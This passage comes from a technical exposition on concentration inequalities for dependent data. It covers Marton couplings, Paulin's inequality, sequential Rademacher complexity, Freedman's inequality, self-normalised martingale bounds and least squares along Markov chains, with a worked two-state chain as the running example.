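$$\mathbb E[g\mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1},X_i=a]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb E[g\mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1},X_i=b].$$

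To bound the difference, we run two copies of the chain, one from $a$ and one from $b$. Each copy must have the right distribution, but the two may depend on each other in any way, so we try to make them meet early and stay together. The state at a later time $j$ matters only if the copies differ there, and then it contributes at most $c_j$. Let $\Gamma_{ij}$ be the largest probability, over all pasts and all pairs $a,b$, that the copies differ at time $j$, with $\Gamma_{ii}=1$ and $\Gamma_{ij}=0$ for $j<i$. The range of $D_i$ is then at most $\sum_j\Gamma_{ij}c_j$, and the rest of the proof goes through as before:

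$$\Pr\big(|g-\mathbb Eg|\ge x\big)\le2\exp\Big(-\frac{2x^2}{\|\Gamma c\|^2}\Big).$$

For independent data the copies agree from the next step on, so $\Gamma$ is the identity matrix and the bound is McDiarmid's inequality. A family of such pairs of paths, one for every past and every pair of current states, is called a *Marton coupling*, after Katalin Marton, who introduced it in 2003.

If both copies of the two-state chain redraw at the same times (with probability 0.1 at each step) and draw the same value, they still differ after $k$ steps with probability $0.9^k$. Each row and column of $\Gamma$ therefore sums to at most 10, which gives $\|\Gamma c\|^2\le100\,\|c\|^2$, but the variance of $\sum_tf(X_t)$ is only 19 times its value for independent data.

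The gap comes from Hoeffding's bound, not from the coupling. When the chain is at A, the forecast of the sum goes up by 1 with probability 0.95 and down by 19 with probability 0.05. These values are 20 apart, exactly the range the coupling gives. Hoeffding's bound uses only this range, so it allows for a variance of $(20/2)^2=100$, but the actual variance is 19 because most revisions are small.

### Paulin's inequality

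The loss is much worse for a slower chain. The factor of 100 is $1/(1-\lambda)^2$, which becomes 10,000 at $\lambda=0.99$, where the true variance factor is 199. Several earlier inequalities have this quadratic dependence, including the one Kontorovich and Ramanan proved with martingales in *Concentration inequalities for dependent random variables via the martingale method*.

Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, removed the square by revealing the path one block at a time. Let $\tau(\varepsilon)$ be the number of steps after which the distributions from any two starting states are within $\varepsilon$ of each other in total variation, and use blocks of that length. If two copies differ in one block, they may differ throughout the next. They then differ in the block after that with probability at most $\varepsilon$, in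 the following one with probability at most $\varepsilon^2$, and so on. The rows of the new $\Gamma$ sum to at most

$$1+1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2+\dots=\frac{2-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Changing a whole block changes $g$ by at most the sum of its $c_j$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that sum is at most $\tau(\varepsilon)$ times the sum of the $c_j^2$. Together these bounds give

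$$\Pr\big(|g-\mathbb Eg|\ge x\big)\le2\exp\Big(-\frac{2x^2}{\tau_{\min}\|c\|^2}\Big),\qquad\tau_{\min}=\inf_{0\le\varepsilon<1}\tau(\varepsilon)\Big(\frac{2-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\Big)^2.$$

Taking $\varepsilon=\frac12$ shows that $\tau_{\min}$ is at most 9 times the mixing time. (The printed proof bounds the norm of $\Gamma$ by $2/(1-\varepsilon)$, which would give 16 instead of 9. But the row and column sums above justify the constant in the theorem.)

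The two-state chain has mixing time 7, so $\tau_{\min}\le63$. Evaluating the formula directly gives $\tau_{\min}=58.9$, attained with blocks of 6 steps and $\varepsilon=0.9^6\approx0.53$. At $\lambda=0.99$ the same calculation gives $\tau_{\min}\approx620$ instead of 10,000. For any class of functions with values in $[-1,1]$, changing one state changes $Z/n$ by at most $2/n$. With $n=100{,}000$ steps, $Z/n$ is therefore within 0.066 of its expected value with 95% confidence.

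For losses in $[0,1]$, the one-sided allowance is 0.030, compared with 0.064 for the deviation term in Mohri and Rostamizadeh's block bound under the same conditions. Paulin's proof also uses blocks but doesn't replace them with independent ones. It therefore has no coupling term to keep small, and its blocks can be 6 steps long instead of 110.

The theorem does not require the chain to start in its stationary distribution or its transition probabilities to stay the same over time. It also covers noisy observations of a chain's states, and the bound then uses the mixing time of the underlying chain. This suits reinforcement learning, where the reward is often random given the state and the action. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) builds on the inequality in this setting. *On the Generalization Gap of Streaming Federated Learning with Markovian Data*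 (2026) uses Marton couplings for data that arrive over time at many separate devices.

*Statistical inference for Linear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (2025) still uses an older textbook version of the inequality, with exponent $-x^2/\big(\frac{32}9t_{\rm mix}^2\|c\|^2\big)$, which depends on the square of the mixing time. Even with $t_{\rm mix}=7$, it gives 0.16 on the two-state chain instead of 0.066. Paulin's bound is smaller for any mixing time of 2 or more.

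All these bounds require a mixing time that the analyst usually has to know beforehand. In *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time*, Judd and Esposito (2026) study a weaker quantity that averages the distance from $\mu$ over starting states instead of taking the worst one. They prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the length of the stationary path needed to estimate even this weaker quantity.

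### Chains with no finite mixing time

A Markov chain can be geometrically ergodic and still have an infinite mixing time. For example, suppose a chain on the positive integers jumps from 1 to $s$ with probability $2^{-s}$, and moves down by one from every other state. It takes $s-1$ steps to get from $s$ to 1, so no fixed number of steps brings the chain close to its stationary distribution from every starting state. The chain is still geometrically ergodic because long excursions from 1 are exponentially rare.

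Dedecker and Gouëzel (2014), in *Subgaussian concentration inequalities for geometrically ergodic Markov chains*, showed that this is enough. For every such chain there is a constant $M_0$ such that, for a stationary start and every $g$ with bounded differences,

$$\Pr\big(|g-\mathbb Eg|>x\big)\le2\exp\Big(-\frac{x^2}{M_0\|c\|^2}\Big).$$

Adamczak had already proved an inequality of this kind for functions that do not depend on the order of the observations, such as suprema, when the minorisation condition holds with $m=1$.

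If we reveal the countdown chain one state at a time, a jump to a distant $s$ can change the forecast by an amount proportional to $s$, which is unbounded. Dedecker and Gouëzel instead choose a set $C$ to which the chain returns quickly, and reveal the path up to the next visit to $C$. If the $c_i$ are small, each change in the forecast is then at most a constant times the length of one excursion, and excursion lengths have exponential tails. If some $c_i$ exceed a fixed threshold $\varepsilon_0$, they hold those coordinates constant, which changes $g$ by at most $\|c\|^2/\varepsilon_0$.

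Exponential tails for the excursions lead to a Gaussian-type bound because $g$ is bounded. If every $c_i$ is 1, $g$ never differs from its average by more than $n$, and for $x\le n$ a tail of $e^{-x}$ is at most $e^{-x^2/n}$. The bound is also compatible with Adamczak's proof that a factor of $\log n$ is unavoidable in a Bernstein-type inequality, because it has $n$ in place of the variance. In the example with loops, the variance of the sum was of order 1 although the path was very long, so the bound gives no information about the deviations that made the logarithm necessary.

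Conversely, if a chain satisfies the inequality for every function with bounded differences, it is geometrically ergodic. To see this for $m=1$, let $C$ be the set in the minorisation condition and apply the inequality to the number of visits to $C$. The chance of fewer than $n\mu(C)/2$ visits in $n$ steps is exponentially small. At each visit the chain regenerates with probability $\theta$, so the chance of at least $n\mu(C)/2$ visits without a regeneration is at most $(1-\theta)^{n\mu(C)/2}$. The wait for a regeneration therefore has an exponential tail, which implies geometric ergodicity.

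Boundedness is also essential, for the same reason as with the stay-or-redraw chain and Gaussian values. The countdown chain starts at $n+N$ with probability $2^{-(n+N)}$ and stays above $N$ for $n$ steps, so the inequality fails for sums of any function of the state that grows to infinity, however slowly.

Dedecker and Gouëzel did not work out $M_0$. Havet, Lerasle and colleagues gave an explicit constant in *A quantitative Mc Diarmid's inequality for geometrically ergodic Markov chains* (2019). They also reported a gap in the original proof for chains that satisfy the minorisation condition only with $m>1$, in a lemma that constructs two copies of the path that meet and stay together. They avoid this construction by replacing the states in $g$ one at a time with a fixed state. Each replacement changes $g$ by an amount whose average depends on the distribution of a single state, so it is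 enough to know how far apart the two copies' distributions are at each time.

On the two-state chain, their constant is about 48,000 with the best choice of its parameters, compared with Paulin's 59. The resulting bound on the average of $f$ over 100,000 steps is 1.9, which is vacuous. The result is useful mainly for chains to which Paulin's theorem does not apply.

### Samson's variance term

Unlike these inequalities, Samson's inequality of 2000 uses the variance of the functions. It holds for chains with a finite mixing time. Its proof uses transportation inequalities, which bound how many states one has to change to turn typical paths into paths from another distribution.

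For a supremum, the cost of changing a state need not be a fixed $c_i$. Suppose the class has mean-zero functions and contains the negative of each of them, and let $\hat f$ attain $Z$ on the path $x$. For any other path $y$,

$$Z(x)-Z(y)\le\sum_{i:\,x_i\ne y_i}\big(\hat f(x_i)-\hat f(y_i)\big)\le\sum_{i:\,x_i\ne y_i}\Big(|\hat f(x_i)|+\sup_f|f(y_i)|\Big).$$

Changing a state now has little effect on the supremum wherever all the functions are small. But $\hat f$ was chosen for $x$, so at $y_i$ it could be as large as any function in the class. This is why Samson's variance term, $\sum_i\mathbb E\sup_ff(X_i)^2$, takes a separate supremum at each observation.

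This is a clear improvement on McDiarmid-type bounds if all the functions vanish on the same 99% of observations, since the variance term is then at most 1% of its maximum. There is almost no improvement for the class with one function for each of 100 cells, where the largest squares added up to nearly $n$.

Localisation has the same problem. Each function near $f^*$ has a small variance, but at any given state some nearby function may still differ a lot from $f^*$. The variance term then stays of order $n$ and the excess risk bound of order $1/\sqrt n$. The problem disappears for classes where functions that are close in mean square are close everywhere, which is also the condition under which Brock and Nagler's coupling length dropped out. For other classes, fast rates on a path require either regeneration or splitting the path into blocks and applying Bousquet's inequality.

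Paulin writes that Marton couplings over blocks would also give Bernstein-type and convex-distance inequalities with constants proportional to the mixing time, but omits them for lack of space.

### A single function and the spectral gap

The Hoeffding bound that Fan and colleagues proved for a single function also holds when the function changes from step to step, as a reward discounted by $\gamma^t$ does. If $f_t$ has values in $[a_t,b_t]$ and the chain is stationary,

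$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t=1}^n\big(f_t(X_t)-\mu(f_t)\big)\ge x\Big)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}\cdot\frac{2x^2}{\sum_t(b_t-a_t)^2}\Big).$$

$1-\lambda$ is the chain's *absolute spectral gap*. Because the functions can change over time, $\lambda$ has to measure how much a step shrinks mean-zero functions, regardless of whether the step also flips their sign. Paulin gives the example of a chain that switches between two states at every step. If $f$ is $1$ at one state and $-1$ at the other, the terms cancel in pairs when $f$ is used at every step, but with $f_t=(-1)^tf$ the sum is $n$ or $-n$.

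Kachaiev (2026), in *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, found a proof that takes only a few lines. Write $P$ for the operator that maps $h$ to its expected value one step ahead, and let $F_t$ multiply a function by $e^{\theta f_t}$. Then

$$\mathbb E\exp\Big(\theta\sum_tf_t(X_t)\Big)=\mu\big(F_1PF_2P\cdots PF_n\mathbf 1\big).$$

Let $Q$ be the corresponding operator for the stay-or-redraw chain with the same $\lambda$ and $\mu$. Both $P$ and $Q$ leave constant functions unchanged. On mean-zero functions, $Q$ multiplies by $\lambda$, and $P$ reduces the root mean square to at most $\lambda$ times its original value. Hence $P=Q^{1/2}KQ^{1/2}$ for some $K$ that never increases the root mean square, and the expectation is at most the product of the norms of $Q^{1/2}F_tQ^{1/2}$.

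Such a norm is at most $r$ if $r>\lambda e^{\theta f}$ everywhere and

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mu\Big(\frac{e^{\theta f}}{r-\lambda e^{\theta f}}\Big)\le1.$$

The fraction is a convex function of the value of $f$, so for a given mean the worst $f$ takes only its two extreme values. The inequality for a two-valued random variable follows from Hoeffding's original lemma.

The proof first writes $e^{\theta S}$ as a product with one factor per step, which is possible for a sum but not for a supremum. The method therefore does not extend directly to $Z$, and the factor of 19 on the two-state chain applies only to one function at a time.

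| Inequality, two-state chain with 100,000 steps | Factor in place of 1 | 95% bound on the deviation | Covers suprema |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid, if the draws were independent | 1 | 0.0086 | yes |
| Fan and colleagues | 19 | 0.037 | no |
| Paulin | 59 | 0.066 | yes |
| Coupling state by state | 100 | 0.086 | yes |
| Havet and colleagues | 48,000 | 1.9 (vacuous) | yes |

For binary variables, *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) sharpens the coupling bound, but again only for averages. Bernstein-type bounds are better when the function has a small variance. Paulin's version for reversible chains (those that look the same when run backwards) uses the function's own asymptotic variance instead of the worst-case value for a given $\lambda$. Fan, Jiang and Sun found that the published proof was incomplete for general state spaces. Paulin's corrected theorem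 requires a finite state space or an even number of steps.

### The expected supremum

Paulin's inequality bounds the distance between $Z$ and $\mathbb EZ$, but does not bound $\mathbb EZ$ itself. The bound is the same for a class of two functions as for an infinite class. A stay-or-redraw chain with $\lambda=0.9$ and $N$ equally likely states shows how much this limitation matters. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between $\mu$ and the fractions of time that the path spends in each state, which is the supremum of the gaps over all sets of states.

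Changing one observation changes $d$ by at most $1/n$, and $\tau_{\min}$ is 58.9 for every $N$. So over 100,000 steps, $d$ is within 0.033 of its average with 95% confidence for any number of states. Paulin bounds the average separately by adding up the standard deviations of the time spent in each state, which gives at most $\sqrt{2N/(n(1-\lambda))}$. This bound is 0.02 for two states and 0.45 for a thousand states, where the true average is about 0.17. At 5,000 states it reaches 1 and is vacuous.

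Rao (2025), in *Towards a Banach Space Chernoff Bound for Markov Chains via Chaining Arguments*, bounds the expectation for general classes without cutting the path. Paulin's Bernstein inequality for reversible chains shows that the gap between the sums of $f$ and $g$ has a Gaussian-type tail governed by their mean-square distance, and an exponential tail governed by their largest difference. Generic chaining works with two distances at once. If the chain is stationary and reversible on a finite state space, and the class consists of mean-zero functions, contains 0 and contains the negative of each of its members, then

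$$\mathbb EZ\le C\Big(\sqrt{\frac n{1-\lambda}}\;\gamma_2\big(\mathcal F,L_2(\mu)\big)+\frac{\gamma_1\big(\mathcal F,\|\cdot\|_\infty\big)}{1-\lambda}\Big),$$

where $\gamma_1$ is Talagrand's functional with $2^k$ in place of $2^{k/2}$.

Chaining with Hoeffding's inequality failed for thresholds because no finite set of them covers the class in the largest-difference distance. Here that distance appears only in the $\gamma_1$ term, which does not grow with $n$. For thresholds on $N$ ordered states, $\gamma_2$ is bounded and $\gamma_1$ is of order $\log N$, so the expected supremum of the average gap is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n(1-\lambda)} + \log N/(n(1-\lambda))$. This bound has the right effective sample size, proportional to $n(1-\lambda)$, but it diverges as $N$ grows and the states approach a continuum. Rao leaves open whether the $\gamma_1$ term can be removed and whether the result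 extends to general state spaces.

Rao also proves a tail bound, but it bounds $Z$ directly, so the factor for higher confidence multiplies the term for the richness of the class instead of being added to it. It is better to use Rao's result only to bound $\mathbb{E}Z$, and Paulin's to bound the deviation of $Z$ from $\mathbb{E}Z$.

On general state spaces, one can bound the expectation by block symmetrisation instead. For losses in $[0,1]$ on data that mix like the two-state chain, the expected largest value of $\mu(f)-\mu_n(f)$ is at most $2\mathfrak R_{454}(\mathcal F)+0.002$. Adding the 0.030 from Paulin's inequality gives a bound that holds for every function in the class at once, with 95% confidence. The complexity term is still the one for 454 independent observations, because the block symmetrisation step is unchanged.

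## Symmetrisation when each observation depends on the past

Symmetrising over blocks shrinks the sample, and exchanging a single observation with its copy changes the distribution of all the later states. Only the last observation can be exchanged without affecting later states, because none follow it. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2013), in *Sequential Complexities and Uniform Martingale Laws of Large Numbers*, therefore start from the end of the path and work backwards.

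They also change the quantity to be bounded. Write $\mathbb E_{t-1}$ for the average given $X_1,\dots,X_{t-1}$. Each $f(X_t)$ is now compared with its own forecast $\mathbb E_{t-1}f(X_t)$ instead of with the long-run average $\mu(f)$, and the supremum becomes

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\big(\mathbb E_{t-1}f(X_t)-f(X_t)\big).$$

For a fixed $f$ the terms are martingale differences whatever the process, so no mixing assumption is necessary.

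### Random signs on a tree

At each step, draw a copy $X_t'$ from the distribution that $X_t$ has given $X_1,\dots,X_{t-1}$. The copies form a *tangent sequence*. They never feed back into the path, since $X_{t+1}$ depends on $X_t$ and not on $X_t'$. The forecast $\mathbb E_{t-1}f(X_t)$ is the average of $f(X_t')$ given the path, so, as for independent data, the expected supremum is at most

$$\mathbb E\sup_f\frac1n\sum_t\big(f(X_t')-f(X_t)\big).$$

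Given the first $n-1$ steps, $X_n$ and $X_n'$ are independent with the same distribution. Exchanging them changes nothing, and we can put a random sign $\varepsilon_n$ in front of the last difference. An exchange at step $n-1$ would still alter the distribution of the last pair. Before moving back, Rakhlin and colleagues therefore replace the average over the last pair by its value at the worst pair of points. What remains no longer depends on how $X_n$ was drawn, so the exchange at step $n-1$ is safe too. Repeating this down to the first step gives

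$$\sup_{x_1,x_1'}\mathbb E_{\varepsilon_1}\sup_{x_2,x_2'}\mathbb E_{\varepsilon_2}\cdots\sup_{x_n,x_n'}\mathbb E_{\varepsilon_n}\;\sup_f\frac1n\sum_t\varepsilon_t\big(f(x_t')-f(x_t)\big).$$

The worst point at step $t$ may depend on the signs before it, but not on $\varepsilon_t$. A choice of worst points is therefore a binary tree, with one point at the root, one for each value of $\varepsilon_1$ below it, and so on. Write $x_t(\varepsilon)$ for the point that the signs $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_{t-1}$ lead to. The *sequential Rademacher complexity* is

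$$\mathfrak R^{\rm seq}_n(\mathcal F)=\sup_{x}\;\mathbb E_\varepsilon\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\varepsilon_tf\big(x_t(\varepsilon)\big),$$

where the outer supremum runs over all trees of depth $n$. Splitting the differences in two shows that the expected supremum above is at most $2\,\mathfrak R^{\rm seq}_n(\mathcal F)$. If every level of the tree holds a single point, the sum is the ordinary signed sum on a fixed sample.

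For many classes, the complexity bound is no worse on a tree than on a fixed sample. Massart's lemma and Dudley's integral hold with the same constants, provided the cover may use a different member to approximate a function on each path through the tree. For linear predictors with $\|w\|\le1$ and $\|x\|\le1$, the complexity is still at most $1/\sqrt n$, because $x_t(\varepsilon)$ does not depend on $\varepsilon_t$ and the cross terms in the earlier calculation therefore vanish.

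Bounding the complexity of the losses by that of the predictors was harder. The contraction inequality of Rakhlin and colleagues has a factor $8L(1+4\sqrt2\log^{3/2}(en^2))$, about $5{,}300L$ at $n=100{,}000$, compared with $L$ for independent data. They left open whether the logarithm was necessary. *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (2021) used a sequential form of generic chaining to prove a tight contraction inequality.

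### What thresholds cost

For the threshold functions on $[0,1]$, the ordinary complexity is at most about $11/\sqrt n$, but the sequential complexity is ½ for every $n$. The tree that shows this has ½ at its root. After a plus sign, the next point is the midpoint of the right half of the current interval, and after a minus sign it is the midpoint of the left half. For any sequence of signs, a function whose threshold lies inside the final interval equals 1 exactly at the points with plus signs. The supremum is therefore the fraction of plus signs, which averages ½. The class of all functions with values in $\{0,1\}$ has the same sequential complexity.

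The same failure can occur with a real process. At each step, let $p$ be the midpoint of the current interval, which starts as $[0,1)$, and let $X_t$ be $p$ or 1 with probability ½ each. The next interval is the right half if $X_t=1$ and the left half otherwise. Take a threshold in the final interval. Its threshold function has forecast ½ and value 0 whenever $X_t=1$, and both are 0 at all other steps. Since $X_t=1$ at about half the steps, the average gap is about ¼, however long the path.

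This process needs another binary digit of precision at every step. On a geometrically ergodic chain, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound of Banerjee, Lei and Mehrotra gives uniform convergence over thresholds. The sequential complexity is the same in both cases because it gives a bound that holds for every process. Up to a factor of 4 and a term of order $1/\sqrt n$, it is the smallest such bound.

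This happens because the functions jump from 1 to 0. If they instead fall from 1 to 0 along a ramp of slope 100, about 50,000 of them cover the class to within 0.001 at every point. Massart's lemma on the tree then bounds the sequential complexity at $n=100{,}000$ by 0.016.

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, connect the trees to prediction against an opponent who chooses the data one point at a time. The *Littlestone dimension* $d$ of a class of classifiers is the depth of the deepest tree on which the class can match every sequence of signs. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. If $d$ is finite, the best possible learner makes between about $\sqrt{dn}$ and $\sqrt{dn\log n}$ more errors in $n$ rounds than the best classifier in the class. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*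 (2021) removed the logarithm from the upper bound. According to *On Equivalence of Martingale Tail Bounds and Deterministic Regret Inequalities* (2015), such guarantees are equivalent to tail bounds for suprema of martingales.

### Freedman's inequality

For a single function, the martingale counterpart of Bernstein's inequality is due to David Freedman, who proved it in 1975. Let $D_1,\dots,D_n$ be martingale differences with $D_t\le b$, and let $V_n=\sum_t\mathbb E_{t-1}D_t^2$ be the sum of their variances given the past. In its usual modern form, the inequality says that

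$$\Pr\Big(\sum_tD_t\ge x\ \text{ and }\ V_n\le v\Big)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{x^2}{2(v+bx/3)}\Big).$$

The proof applies Bernstein's bound on the exponential moment of each $D_t$ given the past to show that $\exp\big(s\sum_tD_t-\varphi(sb)V_n/b^2\big)$ has mean at most 1 for $s>0$, where $\varphi(s)=e^s-s-1$. Markov's inequality then gives the tail bound. The variance $V_n$ is random, so it appears inside the probability.

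On the two-state chain the forecast of $f(X_t)$ is $0.9f(X_{t-1})$, so $D_t=f(X_t)-0.9f(X_{t-1})$. This equals $\pm0.1$ when the chain stays put and $\pm1.9$ when it switches, and its variance given the past is always 0.19. Adding up the differences gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^nf(X_t)=10\sum_{t=2}^nD_t+10f(X_1)-9f(X_n).$$

Freedman's inequality with $v=19{,}000$ and $b=1.9$ bounds the sum of the differences by 377 with 95% confidence. The average of $f$ over 100,000 steps is then within 0.038 of zero, close to the 0.037 that Fan and colleagues' inequality gives.

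The factor of 10 depends on how fast the chain mixes. In general, one solves the *Poisson equation* $g(x)-\mathbb E[g(X_{t+1})\mid X_t=x]=f(x)-\mu(f)$ for $g$, and $g$ is larger when the chain mixes more slowly. So martingale arguments avoid dependence on mixing only for questions about forecasts.

### Every direction at once

Regression needs a supremum. Let $x_t\in\mathbb R^d$ be a feature vector that is known before the noise $W_t$ arrives, and suppose that $W_t$ given the past has mean zero and is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian, so that $\mathbb E_{t-1}e^{sW_t}\le e^{s^2\sigma^2/2}$ for all $s$. Fix a positive definite matrix $V$ and set $V_n=V+\sum_tx_tx_t^\top$. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved in 2011 that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $n$ simultaneously,

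$$\sup_{w\ne0}\frac{\sum_tW_t\langle w,x_t\rangle}{\sqrt{w^\top Vw+\sum_t\langle w,x_t\rangle^2}}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\log\Big(\frac1\delta\sqrt{\frac{\det V_n}{\det V}}\Big)}.$$

The supremum is over the infinite class of linear functions of $x$. The bound is called *self-normalised* because each function's noise is divided by that function's own size along the path. With $S=\sum_tW_tx_t$, the left-hand side equals $(S^\top V_n^{-1}S)^{1/2}$.

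The proof needs no covering numbers. For a fixed $w$, the quantity $\exp\big(\langle w,S\rangle/\sigma-\frac12\sum_t\langle w,x_t\rangle^2\big)$ has mean at most 1. Its average over a Gaussian vector $w$ with mean zero and covariance $V^{-1}$ also has mean at most 1, and the integral works out as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\det V}{\det V_n}}\;\exp\Big(\frac{S^\top V_n^{-1}S}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

This exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, even if the stopping time depends on the data. The resulting bound does not depend on the mixing time. With $\|x_t\|\le1$, $V$ the identity and 100,000 steps, the bound at 95% confidence is $9.9\sigma$ for 10 features and $4.2\sigma$ for one.

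If the noise is bounded by 1 but usually tiny, $\sigma$ can be much larger than the noise's standard deviation. Ziemann (2024), in *A Vector Bernstein Inequality for Self-Normalized Martingales*, gets a Bernstein-type bound by averaging over vectors drawn uniformly from an ellipsoid instead of Gaussian vectors. Several groups later found versions that do not depend on the dimension. *A variational approach to dimension-free self-normalized concentration* (2025) builds one martingale for each direction on the unit sphere, and *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) also treats light-tailed noise. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) applies its bound to sequential choice with yes-or-no rewards, a problem in the theory of exploration.

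### Least squares on the two-state chain

Suppose we observe $Y_t=f^*(X_t)+W_t$ along the two-state chain, where the noise is independent with variance $\sigma^2$. We fit an arbitrary function of the state by least squares, so the fit at each state is the average of the outcomes seen there. If the path visits state $A$ $n_A$ times and state $B$ $n_B$ times, the expected squared error under $\mu$ is $\frac12(\sigma^2/n_A+\sigma^2/n_B)$. With equal counts this is $2\sigma^2/n$, the same as for independent data.

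Unequal counts raise the error. The fraction of time spent at A has variance $19/(4n)$, and a short expansion gives an error of about

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}n\Big(1+\frac{19}n\Big).$$

The factor of 19 that multiplied the variance of the average of $f$ now appears in a correction term instead. At 100,000 steps, dependence raises the error by 0.02%.

Ziemann and Tu (2022) show in *Learning with little mixing* that this happens for many function classes. They assume that the class contains $f^*$ and that the noise is a martingale difference given the past and the current state. Their argument treats the noise and the states separately.

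*The noise.* Let $g=\hat f-f^*$ be the error of the least-squares fit, and write $\|g\|_n^2$ for the average of $g(X_t)^2$ along the path. Since $\hat f$ fits the data at least as well as $f^*$, expanding the squares gives $\|g\|_n^2\le\frac2n\sum_tW_tg(X_t)$. Doubling this inequality and subtracting $\|g\|_n^2$ from both sides,

$$\|g\|_n^2\le\frac1n\sum_t\big(4W_tg(X_t)-g(X_t)^2\big).$$

The supremum of the right-hand side over all differences $g=f-f^*$ is the *martingale offset complexity* $\mathfrak M_n$. The negative squares penalise functions far from $f^*$, which localises the supremum without a fixed-point equation.

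For $N$ functions and $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian noise the bound takes two lines. With $s=1/(8\sigma^2)$, the exponential moment of $4sW_tg(X_t)$ given the past and $X_t$ is at most $e^{8s^2\sigma^2g(X_t)^2}=e^{sg(X_t)^2}$, which the offset cancels exactly. The calculation behind Massart's lemma then gives

$$\mathbb E\,\mathfrak M_n\le\frac{8\sigma^2\log N}n.$$

For linear predictors whose features span the space, maximising over $w$ shows that the offset complexity is $\frac4n$ times the square of the self-normalised norm with $V=0$. This step does not use mixing.

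*The states.* The fit is now close to $f^*$ at the states the path visited. A guarantee under $\mu$ also needs $\|g\|_n^2$ not to be much smaller than its expectation $\|g\|^2$. It may be much larger without doing any harm, so a one-sided comparison is enough, and a lower tail is easier to control because a sum of squares is rarely far below its mean. Ziemann and Tu take the tool from Samson's 2000 paper. For any function $h\ge0$ it gives

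$$\Pr\Big(\sum_th(X_t)\le\tfrac12\sum_t\mathbb Eh(X_t)\Big)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{\big(\sum_t\mathbb Eh(X_t)\big)^2}{8\|\Gamma\|^2\sum_t\mathbb Eh(X_t)^2}\Big).$$

The diagonal entries of $\Gamma$ are 1, and the entry for times $i<j$ is $\sqrt{2\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the most that events up to time $i$ can shift the distribution of the path from time $j$ on, in total variation distance. For the two-state chain, the entries for $i<j$ are $0.9^{(j-i)/2}$, and $\|\Gamma\|^2$ is about 380.

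With $h=g^2$, the exponent compares the mean square of $g$ with its mean fourth power. Ziemann and Tu call the class *hypercontractive* along the trajectory if, for constants $C$ and $\alpha$ between 1 and 2,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac1n\sum_tg(X_t)^4\Big]\le C\,\|g\|^{2\alpha}.$$

The exponent is then at least $n\|g\|^{4-2\alpha}/(8C\|\Gamma\|^2)$. On a finite state space, we can always take $\alpha=2$ and $C$ equal to one over the smallest state probability, so this bound does not depend on $\|g\|$.

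Take 1,000 predictors on the two-state chain, one of them correct, and outcomes in $[0,1]$, so that $\sigma^2\le\frac14$ and $C=2$. The expected excess risk is at most

$$2\,\mathbb E\,\mathfrak M_n+1{,}000\,e^{-n/6{,}080}.$$

The exponential term is the *burn-in*. It is 0.27 at 50,000 steps, which makes the bound useless, and 0.00007 at 100,000 steps, where the whole bound is 0.00035. Integrating the tail bound from the Bernstein inequality for Markov chains that gave fast rates earlier gives an upper bound of 0.028 on the expected excess risk for 1,000 predictors.

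### Infinite classes and the burn-in

For infinite classes Ziemann and Tu need the comparison only at a fixed distance $r$ from $f^*$. If $\mathcal F-f^*$ contains every scaled-down copy of its members, larger differences follow by scaling. They cover the functions with $\|g\|=r$ by a finite set $\mathcal F_r$, to within $r/\sqrt8$ at every point. When $\|g'\|_n^2\ge r^2/2$ for all $g'$ in the cover, $\|g\|_n^2$ is at least $r^2/4-r^2/8=r^2/8$ for everything near it. For $|g|\le B$ and a hypercontractive cover this proves

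$$\mathbb E\|\hat f-f^*\|^2\le8\,\mathbb E\,\mathfrak M_n+r^2+B^2|\mathcal F_r|\exp\Big(-\frac{nr^{4-2\alpha}}{8C\|\Gamma\|^2}\Big).$$

The three terms correspond to a successful comparison, a fit already within $r$ of $f^*$, and a failed comparison. Mixing affects only how small $r$ can be.

The functions on $[0,1]$ with slope at most 1, covered earlier by zigzags, are an intermediate case. If $\mu$ is uniform, a difference $g$ of two such functions that reaches height $h$ must stay above $h/2$ on an interval of length at least $h/4$, so $\|g\|^2\ge h^3/16$. The mean fourth power of $g$ is at most $h^2\|g\|^2$, so the class is hypercontractive with $\alpha=5/3$. The logarithm of the cover's size grows like $1/r$, and the exponential term becomes small once $r^2$ exceeds roughly $(\|\Gamma\|^2/n)^{6/5}$. The leading term, of order $n^{-2/3}$, shrinks more slowly than this threshold. With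 $\|\Gamma\|^2=380$ and constants ignored, it is the larger of the two from about 640,000 steps.

Every bounded class satisfies the condition with $\alpha=1$, but the argument then gives nothing new. The exponent is of order $nr^2/\|\Gamma\|^2$, so $r^2$ must be at least of order $\|\Gamma\|^2/n$, and the leading term depends on mixing again. For thresholds, whose differences take only the values 0 and $\pm1$, slow mixing can in fact worsen the rate. Suppose a stay-or-redraw chain with $\lambda=0.9$ moves on $[0,1]$ with uniform $\mu$, and we observe a threshold function without noise. The path visits only about $n/10$ distinct points, and every threshold between the nearest visited points on either side of the true one fits the data perfectly. The excess risk can then be of order $10/n$, compared with $1/n$ for independent data.

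### When the class does not contain the truth

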